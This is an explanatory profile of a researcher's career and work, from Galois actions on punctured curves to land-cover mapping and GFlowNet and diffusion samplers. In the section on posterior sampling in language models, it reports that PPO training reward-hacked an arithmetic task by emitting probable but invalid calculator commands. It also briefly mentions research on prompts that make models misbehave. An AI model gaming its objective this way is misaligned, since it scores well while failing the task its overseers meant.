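# Esmeralda S. Whitammer (formerly Nikolay Malkin): from mathematics at Yale to machine learning at Mila and Edinburgh

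## Degrees, posts and research group

Esmeralda S. Whitammer is a machine-learning researcher at the University of Edinburgh. They trained as a pure mathematician and now work mostly on methods for probabilistic inference, in which a neural network proposes many possible explanations of some data, each about as often as the data warrant. Whitammer has applied such methods to language models, distant galaxies and evolutionary trees, and has also studied whether a machine's own probability estimates could stop it from doing harm. In May 2026, Whitammer announced in *Papers and presentations* a change of full name from Nikolay Malkin, and asked that citations keep the name on the paper, which is the earlier name for work that first appeared before April 2026. The University of Edinburgh (2026) uses the new name on its staff page.

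Two terms come up throughout this work, and one household example can explain both. Suppose your kitchen lamp won't turn on. The bulb may have died, a fuse may have blown, or the whole street may have lost power, and from experience you put the odds at 6 to 3 to 1. Then you notice that the oven clock is dark too. Say the clock would be dark one time in a hundred with a dead bulb, one time in three with a blown fuse, and every time with a power cut. To apply Bayes' rule, you multiply each starting weight by the probability of a dark clock under that explanation, which gives 0.06 for the bulb, 1 for the fuse and 1 for the power cut. Dividing each by the total, 2.06, gives about 3% for the bulb and 48.5% each for the fuse and the power cut. These three numbers are the *posterior distribution*, the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives to competing explanations once you have seen the data. If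 you kept only one explanation here, you would have to choose arbitrarily between the fuse and the power cut, and you would lose one that is just as likely.

The hard part is dividing by the total. This is trivial with three explanations, but no computer can go through all the images that a distant galaxy might present, or all the family trees that might connect a hundred species, so nobody knows the total. One way round this is *amortised inference*, in which you train a neural network once so that it can then draw approximate posterior samples quickly, instead of computing each posterior afresh. Similarly, after a few thousand calls, an electrician hears "lamp and clock" and thinks of the fuse and the street, in roughly the right proportion, without any arithmetic. The accounting term "amortised" fits because the training takes a lot of computation but each later use takes little. Kim,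 Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive teachers for amortized samplers*, a paper that Whitammer co-wrote, define the task as training a model to approximate a distribution when only its unnormalised weights (the 0.06, 1 and 1 above) are available and exact sampling is infeasible. Because the result is approximate, the network can miss explanations, just as an electrician who has never met a certain fault won't suggest it.

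### Posts

Whitammer received a B.S. in mathematics from the University of Washington in Seattle in 2015, then an M.S. and, in 2021, a Ph.D. in mathematics from Yale. In 2019, before finishing the Ph.D., Whitammer had papers at CVPR and ICLR, leading conferences in computer vision and machine learning. In 2020 they gave two talks on land-cover mapping, in April and August, and one on number theory for Johns Hopkins University in December.

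Whitammer then held a postdoctoral post at Mila, the Québec AI institute, and the Université de Montréal, working with Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning. The post most likely began in 2021, though the month is unknown, and it ended in May 2024. Whitammer's doctorate dates from 2021 and the first papers with Bengio from 2022. A short biography on Underline, a site that hosts conference talks, also describes Whitammer as a postdoc at Mila beside their talk for a November 2021 conference, but it is undated and Whitammer may have supplied it later. Mila has since listed Whitammer in its directory as a collaborating alumnus and, in a later version of the entry, as a Mila research collaborator.

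In July 2024 Whitammer moved to Edinburgh's School of Informatics as a Chancellor's Fellow, a rank roughly equal to lecturer in Britain or assistant professor in the United States. The University of Edinburgh (2024) describes the fellowship as a five-year tenure track with support to move into an open-ended post. Whitammer's would therefore run to about the middle of 2029. The university named 40 fellows that year. It said that Whitammer would develop "the algorithmic foundations of machine reasoning" and apply them to discovery in mathematics and science, in a way that people can understand. It also said the research would contribute to safe and reliable AI. Whitammer's publications since then clearly include work on science and safety, but no title that Whitammer lists for 2025 or 2026 names mathematics as its application.

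Whitammer is also a Fellow of Learning in Machines & Brains, a research programme of CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. Bengio has co-directed the programme. Whitammer spoke at its meetings in December 2023 and November 2024.

### The doctoral mathematics

Whitammer wrote a doctoral thesis, *On the Galois action on motivic fundamental groups of punctured elliptic and rational curves*, under the mathematician A. B. Goncharov.

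A punctured curve is a curve with some points removed. The sphere is the simplest example of a rational curve, and geometers call it a curve because a single complex number is enough to locate a point on it. On a sphere with three points removed, a loop that starts and ends at a fixed point and runs around one of the holes cannot shrink to a point. Two loops count as the same if one can slide into the other, and multiplying two loops means following first one and then the other. With this multiplication, the loops form the *fundamental group* of the punctured sphere. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions of a cubic equation such as y² = x³ − x, plus one point at infinity. Over the complex numbers, it has the shape of the surface of a doughnut.

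The word "Galois" refers to a kind of symmetry in arithmetic. The numbers √2 and −√2 both solve x² = 2, and any equation with whole-number coefficients that holds for one also holds for the other. A Galois symmetry is a rearrangement of the algebraic numbers (the solutions of such equations) that respects addition and multiplication. It might swap √2 with −√2, which forces other numbers to move too. These symmetries scatter neighbouring points widely, so it is surprising that they can act on loops at all.

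Symmetries of numbers can act on loops because of coverings. A covering is a second surface that lies over the first in several layers, like the floors of a car park around a spiral ramp. Walking once around a loop below may take you from one floor to another above, so the finite coverings together record a great deal about how the loops combine. If the original curve has equations with rational coefficients, each finite covering has equations whose coefficients are algebraic numbers. Applying a Galois symmetry to those numbers gives another covering, so the Galois symmetries act on a completed version of the group of loops. One can then ask what this action looks like and how much arithmetic it captures. For the sphere without three points, it captures all of it, since G. V. Belyi proved in 1979 that every Galois symmetry except the trivial one has a visible effect on the group.

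The group of loops is hard to work with directly, so mathematicians often use one of several versions of it that they can handle with linear algebra. Galois symmetries act on one version, and another comes with integrals along paths. A *motivic* fundamental group is a single algebraic object that underlies all of these versions, so a fact about it yields a fact about each. The thesis studies how the symmetries act on this object when the curve is a punctured sphere or a punctured doughnut.

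Two preprints from 2020, both by Whitammer alone, deal with neighbouring questions. One is *Shuffle relations for Hodge and motivic correlators*. Correlators are quantities that Goncharov attached to a punctured curve in order to describe its motivic fundamental group, and the question is which identities hold among them. A close relative of these identities needs only school algebra. Write ζ(a) for the sum of 1/mᵃ over all positive whole numbers m, and ζ(a, b) for the sum of 1/(mᵃnᵇ) over all pairs with m larger than n. Multiply ζ(2) by ζ(3) and sort the resulting terms by whether m is larger than n, smaller, or equal to it:

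ζ(2) · ζ(3) = ζ(2, 3) + ζ(3, 2) + ζ(5).

Numbers can satisfy an identity like this by what looks like luck. A motivic version would show that it comes from the underlying object.

The other preprint is *Motivic fundamental groups of CM elliptic curves and geometry of Bianchi hyperbolic threefolds*. "CM" stands for complex multiplication, which means that the curve has more symmetry than usual. For example, the equation y² = x³ − x still holds when x is replaced by −x and y by iy, where i is the square root of −1. Doing this twice turns y into −y, so the operation behaves like multiplication by i, and all the numbers a + bi, with a and b whole, act on the curve. The same numbers can also be entries in two-by-two matrices that act on three-dimensional hyperbolic space, a space of constant negative curvature. Folding up the space along that action gives a Bianchi threefold. The preprint is about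 the relation between this folded space and the loops on the elliptic curve, which is shaped like a doughnut.

Whitammer has drawn one modest link between their mathematical background and their later work on neural networks, and it concerns aims rather than methods. Having trained in mathematics, they regard human-like symbolic and formal reasoning as a long-term aspiration for AI. In 2024 Whitammer and Bengio also published an article in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* on ideas from machine learning and information theory that might lead towards an "AI mathematician".

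### Collaborators and students

Whitammer's main collaborator during the Yale years was Nebojsa Jojic of Microsoft Research, who co-authored all twelve works on machine learning that Whitammer lists for 2019 to 2021. Most are about satellite images or, from 2021, language; a 2020 preprint is about random walks on graphs. Caleb Robinson co-authored most of the satellite papers. Whitammer published less with Jojic after moving to Montréal, and the last joint works listed are from 2023.

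By then Bengio had taken over that place in the list, co-authoring eleven of the thirteen works for 2023. Most concern generative flow networks, neural networks that build an object step by step. Their recurring younger co-authors include Tristan Deleu, Salem Lahlou, Moksh Jain and Dinghuai Zhang. All four were doctoral students of Bengio's at the time, not Whitammer's, and Aaron Courville co-supervised Zhang. One paper from this group of co-authors, on amortised inference in large language models, received an honourable mention for best paper at ICLR 2024.

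Whitammer's closest senior collaborator on sampling at Edinburgh is Víctor Elvira, who co-wrote four of Whitammer's 2026 conference papers. Whitammer began recruiting immediately on arrival. In November 2024, Murray (2024), in *New Stat-ML staff in Edinburgh and PhD positions*, pointed prospective doctoral students to Whitammer as a recent arrival.

Two doctoral students name Whitammer as a supervisor. Tamogashev started in January 2025, after work on speech enhancement at Samsung Research, and studies how to gradually transform one probability distribution into another. Carter, in *About me*, reports starting in 2025 with Elvira and Whitammer as joint supervisors; Elvira, in *Team*, lists Amos Storkey as a third. In November 2025, Titov (2025), in *Uni Edinburgh*, advertised a studentship with Whitammer, to start in September 2026, on combining the knowledge in language models with continuous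 sensor readings, for instance in health monitoring. The student's model should be able to answer questions in words about what will happen and what would have happened under different circumstances.

Several other Edinburgh students have written papers with Whitammer while working under someone else. Proszewska names Siddharth Narayanaswamy and Stephan Günnemann as supervisors. According to Abel, Ben Sanati, who has written with Whitammer about forgetting in learning systems, has four advisers, including Abel but not Whitammer. Nicola Branchini is in Elvira's team.

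### Themes since 2025

Sampling is the largest theme by a good margin, and it is the subject of all three of Whitammer's papers in the main programme of ICML 2026, another leading conference. Much of this work uses *diffusion samplers*, models that turn random noise into samples from a target distribution through many small random steps. *Discrete diffusion samplers and bridges* (Carter, Choi and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to discrete objects, which consist of separate symbols and do not vary smoothly.

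The many small steps make each sample slow to produce, so Pauline, Tamogashev and colleagues (2026), in a workshop paper that carries Whitammer's present name, train a network to produce a sample in a single step. They start from Markov chain Monte Carlo, an older family of methods in which a random walk moves from candidate to candidate. The rule for each move, called the kernel, ensures that in the long run the walk visits every candidate in proportion to its weight. During training, they push the network's output in the direction in which the kernel would move it. When the kernel no longer changes the distribution of the outputs, that distribution is the target. They found that the one-step sampler did "surprisingly well" against multi-step samplers and the random walk itself, and that it drew samples far more efficiently. The guarantee holds only in the limit, so the evidence for any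 actual trained network is experimental.

A second strand of work, often with former colleagues at Mila, concerns language models. During reinforcement learning (training by reward), a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. Nobody can compute this penalty exactly for a large model, so engineers use estimates, and Whitammer and colleagues compared several. Other papers study how models can reason with less computation and how to find prompts that make a model misbehave, so that its developers can train the behaviour away.

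The scientific applications tend to be in astronomy. With Laurence Perreault-Levasseur, Yashar Hezaveh and others, Whitammer has worked on reconstructing galaxies whose light a nearer galaxy has bent, and on estimating how a telescope blurs a point of light. Other work includes a paper on robot control and research on explanations that a person can read directly, such as formulas and decision trees. Comparatively few papers address harm from AI systems. They include a 2025 conference paper with Bengio and Michael K. Cohen on bounding the probability that an agent's action does harm, and two preprints on how systems can exploit flaws in a model or in a measure of success.

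## Early studies with satellite images and text

Whitammer's formal position at Microsoft Research during the early work with Jojic is uncertain. *Label Super-Resolution Networks* (Malkin, Robinson and colleagues, 2019), published under Whitammer's earlier surname, lists Microsoft Research and Yale as Whitammer's affiliations. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues, 2021) lists both of these and Mila. Several papers on satellite images published between the two list only Yale, and none of these papers gives a job title. Caleb Robinson, then a doctoral student at Georgia Tech, has a similar double listing in 2019, so an internship is perhaps the most likely explanation, but that is a guess.

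### Land cover from coarse labels

A land-cover map records what lies on each patch of ground, such as water, forest, field or pavement. A neural network can learn to draw one from aerial photographs, but it needs many labelled examples, which are expensive. The Chesapeake Conservancy spent ten months and $1.3 million on a map of about 160,000 square kilometres around Chesapeake Bay, with a label for every square metre. A government database already covers the whole United States, but it has only one label for each square of 30 by 30 metres. A label like "Developed, Low Intensity" means only that the square holds some mixture of houses, roads and greenery. Whitammer and colleagues wanted to train a network on these coarse labels to produce a one-metre map.

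Their method relies on knowing roughly what each mixture contains. In Maryland, where both maps exist, a low-intensity square is on average 31% forest, 34% field and 35% impervious surface, meaning roofs, roads and the like. The impervious share varies from square to square, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. A square contains 900 one-metre pixels. The network looks at the photograph and gives each pixel a probability of being impervious, and the average of those 900 probabilities is the share that it predicts for the square. During training, each class in each square adds a penalty to the loss:

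(μ − η)² / 2(σ² + ρ²) + ½ log(2πσ²)

Here μ is the predicted share, η is the known average (0.35) and ρ is the known standard deviation (0.18). The variance of the network's count, σ², is large when its predictions for individual pixels are uncertain.

Suppose the network assigns one class a probability near 1 at every pixel and classifies 20% of the pixels as impervious surface. The first term is then 0.15² / (2 × 0.18²), or about 0.35. It should be this small because many low-intensity squares have few roofs. If the network classified 80% of the pixels as impervious, the term would be about 3.1.

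The second term keeps the network from matching the average exactly by giving every pixel a 35% probability of being impervious, which would make the map useless. In that case σ² is 0.35 × 0.65 / 900, or about 0.00025. If the network instead assigns 99% probability to one class at each pixel, σ² is about 0.00001 and the penalty is lower by roughly 1.6. When the researchers tried simpler losses that compared only the averages, the network either predicted the average at every pixel or gave every pixel the same class, and its accuracy fell below 30%.

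The network can't learn which pixels are roofs from a single square, but it can learn this from many squares together. High-intensity squares are 89% impervious on average and squares of deciduous forest only 1%, so a network that mistakes roofs for trees can't match both figures.

The researchers tested the method on Maryland and the wider Chesapeake region, using photographs from two different years. The table gives the percentage of pixels that each network labelled correctly, first over all land and then over built-up land.

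| Labels used in training | Maryland 2013 | Chesapeake 2013 | Chesapeake 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse, with the average shares as the target for every pixel | 85.5 / 65.1 | 87.9 / 65.6 | 88.6 / 70.2 |
| Coarse, with the matching loss | 82.6 / 74.3 | 87.0 / 73.4 | 82.0 / 73.4 |
| Fine, from Maryland | 91.1 / 80.7 | 87.9 / 71.8 | 67.2 / 71.7 |
| Fine from Maryland plus coarse from the test area | 90.8 / 79.9 | 89.0 / 78.2 | 82.4 / 77.2 |

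The last column holds the best evidence for the method. A network trained only on Maryland's fine labels scored 91.1% in Maryland but 67.2% on the following year's photographs of the wider region. Adding coarse labels from the new area raised the score there to 82.4%. Mapmakers often have good labels for one place but need a map of another.

Over all land, however, the crude method in the first row beat the matching loss in all three tests, by 0.9 to 6.6 points. Most land is uniform forest or field, where the most common class is nearly always right. The matching loss did better on built-up land, where the coarse labels are ambiguous and the problem is hardest.

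All these tests come from one watershed, and even the "coarse" networks used average shares that the researchers had measured from Maryland's fine labels. Shares taken from the database's written definitions gave similar but noisier maps, so the results seem to depend only modestly on those measurements. The experiment could not test whether the shares would carry over to a desert city. The method also works on microscope images of tumours, where it picked out immune cells about as well as the best network with cell-by-cell labels (0.783 against 0.786, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection 1).

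Robinson, Hou and colleagues (2019), in *Large Scale High-Resolution Land Cover Mapping With Multi-Resolution Data*, addressed the problem at the scale of a country, again by combining scarce fine labels with plentiful coarse ones. Georgia Tech announced the result as the first high-resolution land-cover map of the contiguous United States. Most of the country has no fine labels, which made the map hard to produce and also makes it hard to check.

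In 2020 Robinson, Whitammer, Jojic and two others won one track of a contest on a harder version of the task. The satellite images had 10-metre pixels and came from seven places, including Mumbai, Cape Town and the Black Forest. Each coarse label covered a 500-metre square, and the labels' average accuracy across the classes was below 40%. IEEE GRSS, the engineering society that ran the contest, reports that 33 teams reached the final phase. The winners scored 57.5%, and the next three teams scored 57.0%, 56.9% and 56.8%.

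*Global Land-Cover Mapping With Weak Supervision* (Robinson, Malkin and colleagues, 2021) describes how the winning entry worked. The team did not use the 180,662 sets of training images and worked directly on the test images. One part of the entry grouped pixels by their colour and the colours around them. Another used an *epitome*, a small synthetic image that contains a close match for every small patch in the real ones. Malkin, Ortiz and Jojic had already found in *Mining self-similarity* that such simple models could beat deep networks at this kind of task. Finally, the team trained a small neural network to reproduce the combined map. The network was too small to reproduce the speckles and blocky edges, and the smoother result scored about three points higher.

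That took the team to 53.6%. The remaining four points or so, far more than the half-point margin of victory, came from a final blend of the maps, which the team chose with the help of class-by-class scores from the contest's server. Nobody making a real map gets such scores, as Robinson and colleagues acknowledge, though one could estimate them by labelling a sample of pixels by hand. The reference map agreed with a human inspector on only 82.4% of sampled points. So the contest is decent evidence that simple models could keep up with deep networks on these data in 2020, but very weak evidence that the winning entry was better than the next three. Whitammer lists work on satellite images up to 2022 and none since.

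### Distant words and word order

The early work on language used models that others had already trained. In *Coherence boosting*, Malkin, Wang and Jojic (2022) argued that the language models of the time gave too little weight to words far back in a text. For example, a story might say that a woman left her umbrella on a train and, two pages later, that she "went back to look for her ...". The last few words fit "phone" or "keys" just as well as "umbrella", so a model needs the start of the story to predict the right word.

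Their remedy is to run the same model twice, once with the whole text and once with only the last few words, and to contrast the two predictions. In its simplest form, each candidate for the next word gets the score

log p(word | whole text) − a · log p(word | last few words)

where a is a positive number. Say the whole text gives "umbrella" a probability of 0.2 and "phone" 0.3, while the last few words give them 0.02 and 0.3. With a = ½, the method divides each first number by the square root of the second, which gives 1.41 for "umbrella" and 0.55 for "phone". The umbrella moves from second place to first, because its probability depended on the distant text.

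The researchers tried this on eight GPT models, with tasks that included predicting the last word of a passage and answering multiple-choice questions, and found gains without any further training. Since the network never changes, it must already have contained the information about distant words, and ordinary prediction underused it, though the experiment doesn't explain why. The size of the gain depends on the choice of a and the length of the short context. These models are now several generations old, so the finding doesn't show how current models treat a long text. Whitammer's later work on language models turned to posterior sampling.

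The word-order study is closer to linguistics. "The scared mouse chased the hungry cat" and "The hungry cat chased the scared mouse" contain the same words but describe different events. Such pairs are easy to invent, but Whitammer and colleagues wanted to know how often they occur in ordinary English. If people can usually rebuild a sentence from a jumbled list of its words, then word order adds little information to the words themselves.

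Trying every order is impractical because twenty different words can be arranged in more than two quintillion ways. The researchers' program starts with a random order and uses GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to estimate how probable it is. It then cuts the sentence in three to five places, rearranges the pieces, and keeps the new order if GPT-2 gives it a higher probability. To find promising cuts, the program estimates how well each word would follow every other word.

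In one experiment, the researchers withheld from GPT-2 the order of the seven tokens (words or parts of words) just before the one it had to predict. The true order was the most probable of the 5,040 possible orders 83% of the time. GPT-2 predicted the next token correctly 38.1% of the time when given the true order, 36.3% when all the orders were weighted by their probability, and 14.3% when they were weighted equally.

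Another experiment used GLUE, a standard set of language tests from that period. The researchers trained BERT, another language model, on normal sentences, then tested it on normal, randomly shuffled and rebuilt ones. In judging whether film reviews were positive, it scored 91.9% on normal sentences, 80.7% on shuffled ones and 86.0% on rebuilt ones. In judging whether sentences were grammatical, which depends on word order, its score fell from 58.2 to 0.4 after shuffling and recovered only to 39.2 after rebuilding.

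The researchers concluded that the words alone account for at least 94% of the accuracy on sentiment. This figure is a bit generous because it counts from zero, and guessing gets about half of such questions right. Counting from 50%, the rebuilt sentences keep 36 of 42 points, or 86%, which is still a large share.

I think the more important caveat concerns GPT-2, which had learned English from text in its normal order.

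The program could rebuild sentences only because GPT-2 had already learned English syntax. Word order is therefore mostly redundant for a reader who knows the language, but the result leaves open whether anyone could learn the language without it. Even such a reader can rebuild a sentence wrongly. In one Wikipedia sentence, an essay by Mao furthered a thesis of Marx and Lenin, and in the program's version Marx and Lenin furthered Mao's. Three people compared 250 rebuilt Wikipedia sentences with the originals. More than half of those under 20 words kept the same or a similar meaning, but the proportion dropped sharply for longer ones. The researchers also warned against applying the finding to languages such as Russian, where word endings convey some of the information that word order conveys in English.

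A later study, *Word Order and World Knowledge* (2024), compared models of natural and shuffled text on word analogies. Shuffling sometimes lowered the scores slightly and sometimes raised them, possibly because such tasks never needed word order. If so, little can be learned about it from them.

*Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* (2026) extends the question to learning and to languages other than English. The researchers took parallel texts in several languages and shuffled the words to a degree set by a single number. At zero, every order is equally likely; large positive values leave the sentence almost intact, and large negative values nearly reverse it. This let them study how a language's vocabulary affects how easily a model learns its word order. The 2021 design could not have tested this, because its models had all learned from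 ordered text.

### Donors and speeches in Congress

Whitammer and Jojic also worked with political scientists on a study of money in politics, *Donor activity is associated with US legislators' attention to political issues* (Goel, Malkin and colleagues, 2023). The researchers collected the floor speeches of 758 members of the House of Representatives from 1995 to 2018 and matched them with donations from 1,002 political action committees, the bodies through which companies and unions give money to candidates. A program sorted the speeches into 60 topics and calculated how each member divided their attention among them. The researchers then tried to predict that division from a member's party, home state, committee seats or list of donors, and tested the predictions on members whose data had not been used to train the model.

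The donor list gave the best predictions, both over the whole period and in each of the twelve two-year Congresses. When the researchers randomly swapped donor lists among members, the predictions became worse than those made with no information, so the length of the list does not explain its success.

These results don't show that donations change what members talk about, and Goel and colleagues make no claim about cause. In February 2015, for example, Representative John Kline argued in several speeches against federal funding for education, and the next day a committee for for-profit colleges gave him $5,000, well above its average gift of about $1,860. The money could have been a reward, part of a longer effort to influence him, or support for someone who already agreed. Speeches and donations may also have a common cause. A member from a farming district will probably talk about farming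 whoever funds the campaign, and farm groups will donate because of the district too. A list of 1,002 possible donors can reflect such local detail much better than a party or state, so it might predict speeches well even if money had no influence. The researchers suggest looking next at members who suddenly take up an issue they usually ignore, and checking whether donors with a stake in it gave before or after the speech.

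## Theory and experiments on sampling with neural networks

A chemist looking for a drug might use a program to predict how strongly any molecule will bind to a protein. The program makes mistakes, and one mistake can spoil a whole batch if the chemist sends the laboratory a hundred near-copies of the top-scoring molecule, so a varied batch is safer. Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to produce near-copies because it trains a network to get the highest average reward, which the network can do by building the same molecule every time. A *generative flow network* (GFlowNet) also builds objects step by step, but it learns to produce each one with probability proportional to its reward, so a molecule with a reward of 6 should turn up twice as often as one with a reward of 3.

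The idea comes from Emmanuel Bengio, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation*, which Whitammer did not co-author. The paper treats building a molecule as water running through pipes. The water enters at an empty molecule, passes through junctions that stand for half-built ones, and leaves at the finished molecules, where each outflow equals that molecule's reward. If the network picks each step with probability proportional to the flow in each pipe, it produces finished molecules in proportion to their rewards. To teach the network the flows, training penalizes any difference between the water entering a junction and the water leaving it. The requirement that the two be equal is called flow matching.

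The pipes can merge, which matters because most molecules can be built in several orders. A simpler method that treats each order as a separate object will produce a molecule with ten building orders ten times too often, and large molecules have very many.

In the best run, the network found 2,339 different molecules with a predicted score above 8. The 300,000 molecules used to train the predictor included only 233 such molecules. The network's best 1,000 molecules were also more varied, with an average similarity of 0.44, compared with 0.62 for PPO, a standard reward-maximising method, and 0.59 for MARS, which explores by a random walk. All these scores came from the predictor, not laboratory tests.

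### Trajectory balance

Flow matching checks each state in the building sequence separately, so it learns slowly. When the network finds a good molecule, the error appears first at the last state, and the correction reaches the early choices only as training revisits the states before it. *Trajectory balance* (Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues, 2022) replaced these local checks with one condition on the whole sequence.

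To derive it, calculate the flow along one sequence in two ways. Going forwards, the total flow is Z, the sum of all the rewards, and each step takes a share of it equal to the network's probability of choosing that step. Going backwards from the finished object x, the flow that arrives there is the reward R(x), and a set of backward probabilities divides it among the different ways of having built x. The two answers must agree:

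Z × (product of forward probabilities) = R(x) × (product of backward probabilities)

The loss is the squared logarithm of the ratio between the two sides, so it is zero when they are equal. The network learns the forward probabilities and Z together, and it can also learn the backward probabilities.

If the loss is zero for every sequence, the network samples exactly in proportion to reward. This follows from summing the equation over all the sequences that end in x. The right side becomes R(x), because the backward probabilities of those sequences sum to 1. The left side becomes Z times the probability of producing x, so that probability is R(x)/Z.

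Suppose there are only two objects, the pair ab with reward 3 and the pair ac with reward 1. You can build each pair in two orders, so Z is 4 and each backward probability is 1/2. Each order of ab must then carry a flow of 1.5, and each order of ac a flow of 0.5. The flow through a as first letter is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, so the network should start with a half the time. It should start with b with probability 1.5/4 = 0.375 and with c with probability 0.5/4 = 0.125. After a, it should choose b with probability 1.5/2 = 0.75 and c with probability 0.25. After b or c, only a can follow. The probability of ending with ab is

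0.5 × 0.75 + 0.375 × 1 = 0.75

or three times in four, as the rewards require.

An untrained network might choose evenly at every step and so produce ab only half the time. With Z already at 4, the order "c, then a" has a forward side of 4 × 1/3 = 1.33 and a backward side of 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.96. For "b, then a" the sides are 1.33 and 1.5, so the loss is only 0.01. Training will therefore change the probability of starting with c much more than the probability of starting with b.

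Whitammer and colleagues compared the new loss, trajectory balance, with flow matching and detailed balance, an earlier condition that applies to a single step. One test used an artificial grid with high rewards near the corners and almost none in between. All three losses eventually reached the same accuracy, but detailed balance and trajectory balance tended to do so faster than flow matching, with trajectory balance slightly ahead on the four-dimensional grid. The errors of PPO and a random-walk method were too large to fit on the graph.

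The molecule task has about 10¹⁶ possible molecules. Training with trajectory balance made the network's probabilities follow the rewards of unseen molecules more closely than training with either older loss did. It was also up to five times faster than training with flow matching, which requires listing every partly built molecule that could have led to the current one.

Another task was to generate peptides (short proteins) that might kill microbes. The reward was a classifier's estimate of the probability that a peptide kills microbes. Each method generated 2,048 peptides, and the table describes its best hundred. Diversity is the average number of single-letter edits needed to turn one peptide into another.

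| Method | Average reward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet, trajectory balance | 0.85 | 18.35 |
| GFlowNet, flow matching | 0.78 | 12.61 |
| Soft actor-critic (reinforcement learning) | 0.80 | 8.36 |
| Actor-critic with a bonus for randomness | 0.79 | 7.32 |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | 0.75 | 12.56 |

The advantage is modest in reward but large in diversity. The network writes each peptide from left to right, so there is only one order in which to build it, and every backward probability is 1. The improvement over flow matching in this test must therefore come from evaluating whole sequences rather than from better handling of merging paths. In a similar test with strings of 120 bits and 60 hidden targets, trajectory balance also found more of the targets and found them sooner.

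The drawback is noise, since a loss that depends on every step of a long sequence varies a lot from one sequence to the next. Whitammer later co-wrote a paper that proposed balancing parts of a sequence as a compromise.

### The link with variational inference

*Variational inference* is an older approach that approximates a hard-to-sample target distribution with the closest model from a family that is easy to sample. The measure of closeness is often the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which can be estimated by drawing samples from the model and averaging the logarithm of the ratio of the model's probability to the target's. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match.

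Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues (2022) proved in *GFlowNets and variational inference* that GFlowNet training and variational inference partly coincide. If the training sequences come from the network itself, the average gradient of the trajectory-balance loss with respect to the forward probabilities is twice the gradient of the reverse KL divergence. Both methods therefore update the network in the same direction on average, and when the backward probabilities are fixed, they differ only in the amount of noise.

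Trajectory balance and the reverse KL divergence differ when the sequences come from another source, such as a version of the network that explores more. Using another source is often useful, because a network trained only on its own output may never find some of the sequences it should produce. But the reverse KL divergence is an average over the network's own samples, so each sequence from another source has to be weighted by its probability under the network divided by its probability under that source. If the network would produce a sequence half the time and the other source does so one time in a hundred, the weight is 50, and a few such sequences can dominate the average. Trajectory balance needs no weights, because the correct network has zero loss on each sequence separately. It therefore doesn't matter how often each sequence comes up, as long as all of them can.

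The researchers tested this on graphs that show which variables depend directly on which others. With five variables there are about 29,000 possible graphs, few enough to compute the true posterior distribution exactly. They measured the mismatch between each method's distribution and the true one, where 0 is a perfect match. When the methods were trained on their own samples, trajectory balance scored 0.277 and variational inference a similar 0.306, as the theorem predicts. With exploratory samples, trajectory balance improved to 0.0005 and variational inference worsened to 0.656. Detailed balance did about as well as trajectory balance, so the benefit comes from using exploratory samples without weights, not from one particular loss.

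Variational methods, which minimise a divergence directly, may still have a place in training GFlowNets. *On Divergence Measures for Training GFlowNets* (2024) examines when this approach works well for both continuous and discrete objects.

### Posterior sampling in language models

A language model writes from left to right, so it has trouble filling in a missing middle. Suppose a story begins "The cat was hungry" and ends with the cat sleepy and full. The model can easily calculate the probability of the whole story with any given middle sentence, but it can't easily sample middle sentences in proportion to those probabilities. In *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) trained the model as a GFlowNet, using the probability of the whole story as the reward. The loss was related to trajectory balance but also compared parts of a sequence.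 The same method applies to reasoning, with the question as the beginning, the answer as the end and the chain of thought as the missing middle. The paper received an honourable mention at ICLR 2024.

A simple experiment shows how this differs from maximising reward. The researchers asked a model for a random whole number between 0 and 100, with every number equally likely. The untrained model produced some numbers much more often than others. Training with PPO made it produce valid numbers but did not correct this imbalance, because all valid numbers earned the same reward. GFlowNet training reduced the KL divergence from the uniform distribution from 3.37 to about 0.0001.

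One of the four larger tasks was to continue a text. The trained GFlowNet found more probable sentences than the best standard search method. With five times the computation, that method's sentences were about as probable as the GFlowNet's, but less varied. Another task was to fill in the fourth sentence of a five-sentence story. GPT-4 rated the GFlowNet's sentences 3.4, compared with 2.7 for supervised fine-tuning (training on worked examples) and 2.4 for prompting.

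The GFlowNet scored 71.4% at classifying sentences from film reviews as fact or opinion when given ten labelled examples, compared with 64.3% for supervised fine-tuning. With twenty examples, the scores were 81.1% and 69.1%. With fifty, supervised fine-tuning scored higher, 89.7% to 87.7%, so the GFlowNet helped only when labels were very scarce.

The last task was to add and subtract several numbers with a calculator that accepts only two at a time. The models trained on sums with three or four numbers, and the researchers also tested them on sums with five.

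| Method | Three numbers | Four numbers | Five numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet | 95.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| PPO | 30.6% | 13.7% | 5.6% |

PPO did badly partly because of *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the stated objective without achieving what the objective was meant to measure. PPO found chains of symbols that the language model considered probable but that weren't valid calculator commands. The GFlowNet avoided this problem and spread its attempts over many chains. It got nearly all the three-number sums right, but still got most of the five-number ones wrong.

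The largest model in these experiments had 6 billion parameters, but Hu and colleagues expected larger models to benefit too. They also pointed out that the method improves how a model uses its knowledge without improving the knowledge itself, so any errors in it will remain.

### Diffusion samplers

From 2023, Whitammer worked increasingly on continuous objects, such as images, and on diffusion samplers. The many small steps a diffusion sampler takes from noise to a finished sample form a building sequence, so trajectory balance applies, with probability densities in place of probabilities. Whitammer co-wrote the theory extending GFlowNets to continuous objects, published in 2023, and a 2024 paper on training diffusion samplers with sequences from other sources.

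One use is to steer an image generator that already exists. Say you have a generator of handwritten digits and want only even ones. The target weights each image by its original probability times a reward for being even. Nobody can easily calculate the original probability of a finished image, because so many noisy paths lead to it, but calculating the probability of one path is simple. The condition is therefore

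Z × (new probability of the path) = reward × (original probability of the path)

If this holds for every path, the new generator draws from the right posterior distribution. Whitammer and colleagues at Mila developed this approach in 2024.

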